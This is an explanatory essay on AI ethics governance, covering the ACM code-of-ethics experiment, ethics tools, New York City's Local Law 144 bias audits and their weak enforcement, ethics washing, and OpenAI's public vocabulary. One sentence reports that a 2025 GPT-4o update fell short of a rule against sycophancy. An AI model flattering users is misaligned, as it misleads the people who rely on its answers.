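Accountability has changed most. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, whereas a professional body in computing can only expel a member, and most developers could still carry on working after that. European regulators can now fine developers' employers for some breaches, although the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. Mittelstadt wrote that starting from principles could count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear fiduciary duties. Europe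 has met about half of that test, because its law drew on earlier ethical guidelines but did not create the fiduciary duties.

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, defend principles against the complaint that they are too vague to use. Like Ratti, they compare principles to a constitution, which nobody criticises for failing to regulate medical appliances. They add that medicine and research ethics show that people can put abstract principles into practice. Their appeal to medicine doesn't refute Mittelstadt, who agrees that principles work there but credits medicine's institutions. The comparison with a constitution is better, though a constitution also depends on courts and a legislature.

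Another reply is that the United States was still building its system of research ethics when the Belmont Report set out its principles in 1978. It developed the principles and the review boards in the same period, and each made the other more useful. If AI development lacked such institutions in 2019, that was a reason to build them. Mittelstadt would probably agree, since he proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and paying more attention to the ethics of whole companies than to that of individual engineers.

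### The ACM experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing, says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes decisions, using 63 students and 105 professional developers in the United States. They had first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions at work, but found that people might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. So they wrote short scenarios, many based on dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum.

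Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". In one scenario, a developer could either download data onto a personal hard drive to continue working at home or stay longer at work.

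The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. It had little room to change students' answers in the hard-drive scenario, because 32 of the 34 who had not seen the code already chose to stay late. The largest gap among the professionals was in another intellectual property dilemma, where 71 per cent of those who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not. But with 11 scenarios and two groups of participants, at least one gap that large would appear by chance fairly often.

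The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, if the code had changed the answers of 10% of professionals in a given scenario, the researchers would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting it. They also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics, so a code might still do some good in a company that never mentions the subject. And they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

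One of the scenarios resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them was willing to write such software. The other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories of well-known failures may influence developers more than codes do. That fits Mittelstadt's account of how medicine learned, but the study did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow news about corporate scandals may have been more cautious anyway.

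Software teams have also changed since 2018. A developer who only approves an AI agent's work may overlook the ethical choices in it, and a code of ethics can't help her with choices she doesn't notice.

Stronger evidence comes from a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues, which statistically pooled earlier studies. According to Mittelstadt, it found that having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour at work unless organisations made the code part of their culture and enforced it. The meta-analysis covers far more people than the ACM experiment, but presumably few of them were AI developers, and companies that enforce their codes may have been more honest to begin with.

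### What practitioners lack

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022, *AI Ethics*) surveyed 99 practitioners and lawyers from 20 countries about what stands in the way of ethics in AI. About 82 per cent agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was a challenge, 70 per cent that legal frameworks were missing, and 69 per cent that there were no bodies to monitor the industry. Yet 77 per cent said their own organisations considered ethics in AI projects or developed policies on it. Perhaps many organisations had policies that their staff did not know how to apply.

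These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Khan and colleagues finished collecting answers in April 2022, before the EU adopted the AI Act. They also recruited respondents through business contacts and social media and asked them to rate a ready-made list of challenges, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

Researchers have produced many tools to supply the missing knowledge. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources and sorted the tools they found into a grid of five principles and seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring. A developer worried about fairness while collecting training data could look for relevant tools in the matching cell.

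The tools were spread very unevenly across the cells. The largest group explained the decisions of systems that had already been built, probably because explanation looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. Few tools dealt with putting a system into use, and even fewer with judging its effects on society as a whole. Most gave little help on how to use them, and those that came with code often had poor documentation and required considerable skill.

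Some ethics tools could make things worse. One popular kind explains a program's decision by telling people what would have changed it. Suppose a lender's program rejects a woman's mortgage application partly because of her sex. The lender could hide the discrimination by telling her, truthfully, that she would have got the mortgage with a much higher income.

In 2021, Morley and colleagues concluded that almost all such tools were either too flexible, so that a company could pick whichever version of fairness suited it, or too strict to fit different circumstances. Many could detect a bias in data without helping anyone to correct it. Teams also tended to use a tool once, for the sake of compliance, and then forget about it. There was still little evidence that any of the tools made AI systems easier to govern. (Several of the authors had worked for Digital Catapult, a British organisation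 that offers start-ups an ethics framework of this kind.)

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's April 2026 guide suggests that useful advice still often fails to reach the people who need it.

### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City turned a principle of fair hiring into a legal duty with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), this was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among applicants must commission an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

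Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain how an auditor calculates impact ratios. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median for the whole sample. Each group's share is then divided by the highest group's share to give its impact ratio. The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

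Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate men do, and the published audit doesn't show it.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 may keep using the tool under this law, though it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. The law does not use the regulators' four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

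Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding in *Null Compliance* that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8, because each report can contain many ratios. *Null Compliance* covered 386 ratios from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 per cent of reports with 30 ratios would include at least one that did.

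Many of the figures rest on poor data. Auditors may use invented test data if an employer has too little of its own, and one used scores from a random number generator. They may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. And 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this matters, let *s* be the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

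*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The reported ratio is 0.8. If all 50 were women, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, depending on how many of them were selected. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

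### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no audit report for about 95 per cent of the employers, but this doesn't show that those employers were breaking the law.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms buy the same program. The first gives the program's score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. The second gives the score 30 per cent, and the interview and test 35 per cent each. Only the first needs an audit. An outsider can't see these weights, and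 each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. Only some of them would be violations:

| What the employer has done | Is it a violation? |
| --- | --- |
| Uses no such tool | No |
| Uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it has decided wrongly |
| Sent the notice to candidates by email or post | No, though the audit must still be online |
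| Published the documents where hardly anyone will find them | Possibly, since the audit must be clear and conspicuous |
| Has never heard of the law | Yes, if it uses a tool that the law covers |
| Is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| Has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |

The paper's title is its term for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

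An employer may reasonably decide to keep an audit private and risk a fine. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which the paper puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes a bad result in good faith. The law therefore gives employers with poor results the strongest reason not to publish them, even though their applicants most need the information.

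The city was unlikely to catch violations because its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, and rejected applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's checks. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This is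 better evidence of weak enforcement than the students' search because it compares two sets of inspectors, though the 17 instances were not confirmed violations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve. DCI sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

The city also has trouble tracking its own tools. A later state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI systems they use (City & State, 2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

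Local Law 144 led dozens of employers and vendors to publish figures that they would probably have kept to themselves, but whether it made hiring fairer is unknown. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones, but few applicants will ever find an audit. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register where every audit stays available. That would be cheap and very useful to researchers, but it wouldn't reveal employers who wrongly decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

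### Ethics washing

Some critics think that ineffective guidelines suit the companies that publish them. They accuse companies of "ethics washing", or announcing principles to look responsible and avoid regulation. Mittelstadt finds the charge difficult to dismiss. Signing a vague code requires nothing of a developer and may improve its reputation at once, and it gives politicians a reason not to legislate. Politicians may delay a law for this reason even when the company's staff sincerely believe in its principles.

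A defender can reply that critics can hold a company to a published commitment. Journalists can quote it, employees can appeal to it, and a regulator may be able to treat a broken promise to customers as deception. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract with the Pentagon after its employees protested. Mittelstadt finds such protests somewhat encouraging, but he points out that employees who speak up often suffer serious personal consequences, and he thinks the public shouldn't have to rely on their courage.

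This reply is stronger when the commitment is specific. If the operator of a therapy chatbot promises never to give conversations to insurers, one leaked contract can prove that it lied. It could probably defend almost anything it does under a vaguer promise to respect human dignity. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to the specific kind. Critics have used its rule against sycophancy to show that a 2025 update to GPT-4o fell short, though the company can still rewrite the rule whenever it likes.

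The EU published ethical guidelines for AI in 2019 and then turned parts of them into the AI Act. This is evidence against the most sweeping criticism of such guidelines, that they prevent legislation. The EU might have legislated sooner without them, but there is no way to test this.

Companies can also use a legal requirement to improve their image. One vendor wrote that its audit under Local Law 144 ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. News reports made a similar mistake when the law took effect, describing it as proof that hiring software was free of bias.

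### OpenAI's public vocabulary

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for evidence of ethics washing in what OpenAI has published. They collected 424 articles from its website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, and reviewed 180 research publications. Only 16 of the web articles (3.8 per cent) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the publications (17.2 per cent). In 2024, the web articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most uses of the word announced a new compliance officer, and every use was in the title of his previous job at Uber. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

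Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary of safety and alignment, which favours technical staff and leaves out questions of justice. They also report finding significant ethics washing.

The study supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows which words OpenAI preferred, and that "safety" and "risk" became far more common after 2022. But words are weak evidence of conduct. A company can adopt an ethical rule, such as that a model must not lie, without using the word "ethics", and it can mention ethics often while ignoring it. Showing ethics washing would require comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did. The result is also slightly odd evidence of ethics washing, since the usual charge is that companies talk about ethics too much and do too little. Wilfley and colleagues would presumably answer that talk of safety now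 serves the same purpose.

These counts need careful interpretation. OpenAI's web articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, but Wilfley and colleagues read the phrases around the word and found that it mostly had a technical sense, the rule a program uses to choose its next action. The gap between web articles and research publications may also partly reflect their length, because a longer text has more chances to include any given word. If "ethics" appeared at random and equally often per page in both, publications would only need to be five times as long as web articles to produce figures of roughly 3.8 and 17.2 per cent.

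The study covers one company and ends in July 2025, so it doesn't include the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI organised around values such as honesty and care.

### Guidance, sanctions and law compared

| | Best evidence | What researchers found | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary guidance | A randomised experiment with 168 students and developers | No detectable effect on their choices | Too small to detect a modest effect, and measured only intentions |
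| Professional sanction | Pooled studies of codes of conduct at work | Codes matter where organisations enforce them | Few AI developers, and no random assignment |
| Law | A search of 391 employers' websites and a state audit of enforcement in New York | Few published audits, and weak enforcement | Nobody knows how many employers had to publish, or whether hiring became fairer |

Voluntary guidelines have come closest to being properly tested, and the results are discouraging. The case for professional sanctions is more hopeful but indirect, because AI developers generally do not need a licence that a professional body could revoke. Lawyers and doctors do, so it is easier to sanction a professional who relies on a bad AI tool than the person who built it. Legal duties apply most widely, because they cover even companies that would never sign a code, but New York's experience suggests that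 a law without inspections may achieve little more than a guideline.

Enforcement seems to matter more than whether a rule appears in a code or a statute. The pooled studies support this directly, and New York's experience is at least consistent with it. But this is an inference from other workplaces and one city, and it does not show whether the enforced rules are good. Even if an inspector made every employer publish its impact ratios, the inspector would still miss women who were never interviewed, because the audit measured scores above the median.

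New York could test the effect of enforcement at little cost. The department could pick 400 large employers at random and write to 200 of them, asking each to publish its audit or explain within 60 days why it doesn't need one. If 15 per cent of the employers that received a letter had an audit online at the end, compared with 5 per cent of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The explanations would also show how many employers use a tool but think the law doesn't cover it. To find out whether applicants were better off, the department would have to ask both groups of employers whom they had interviewed and hired.
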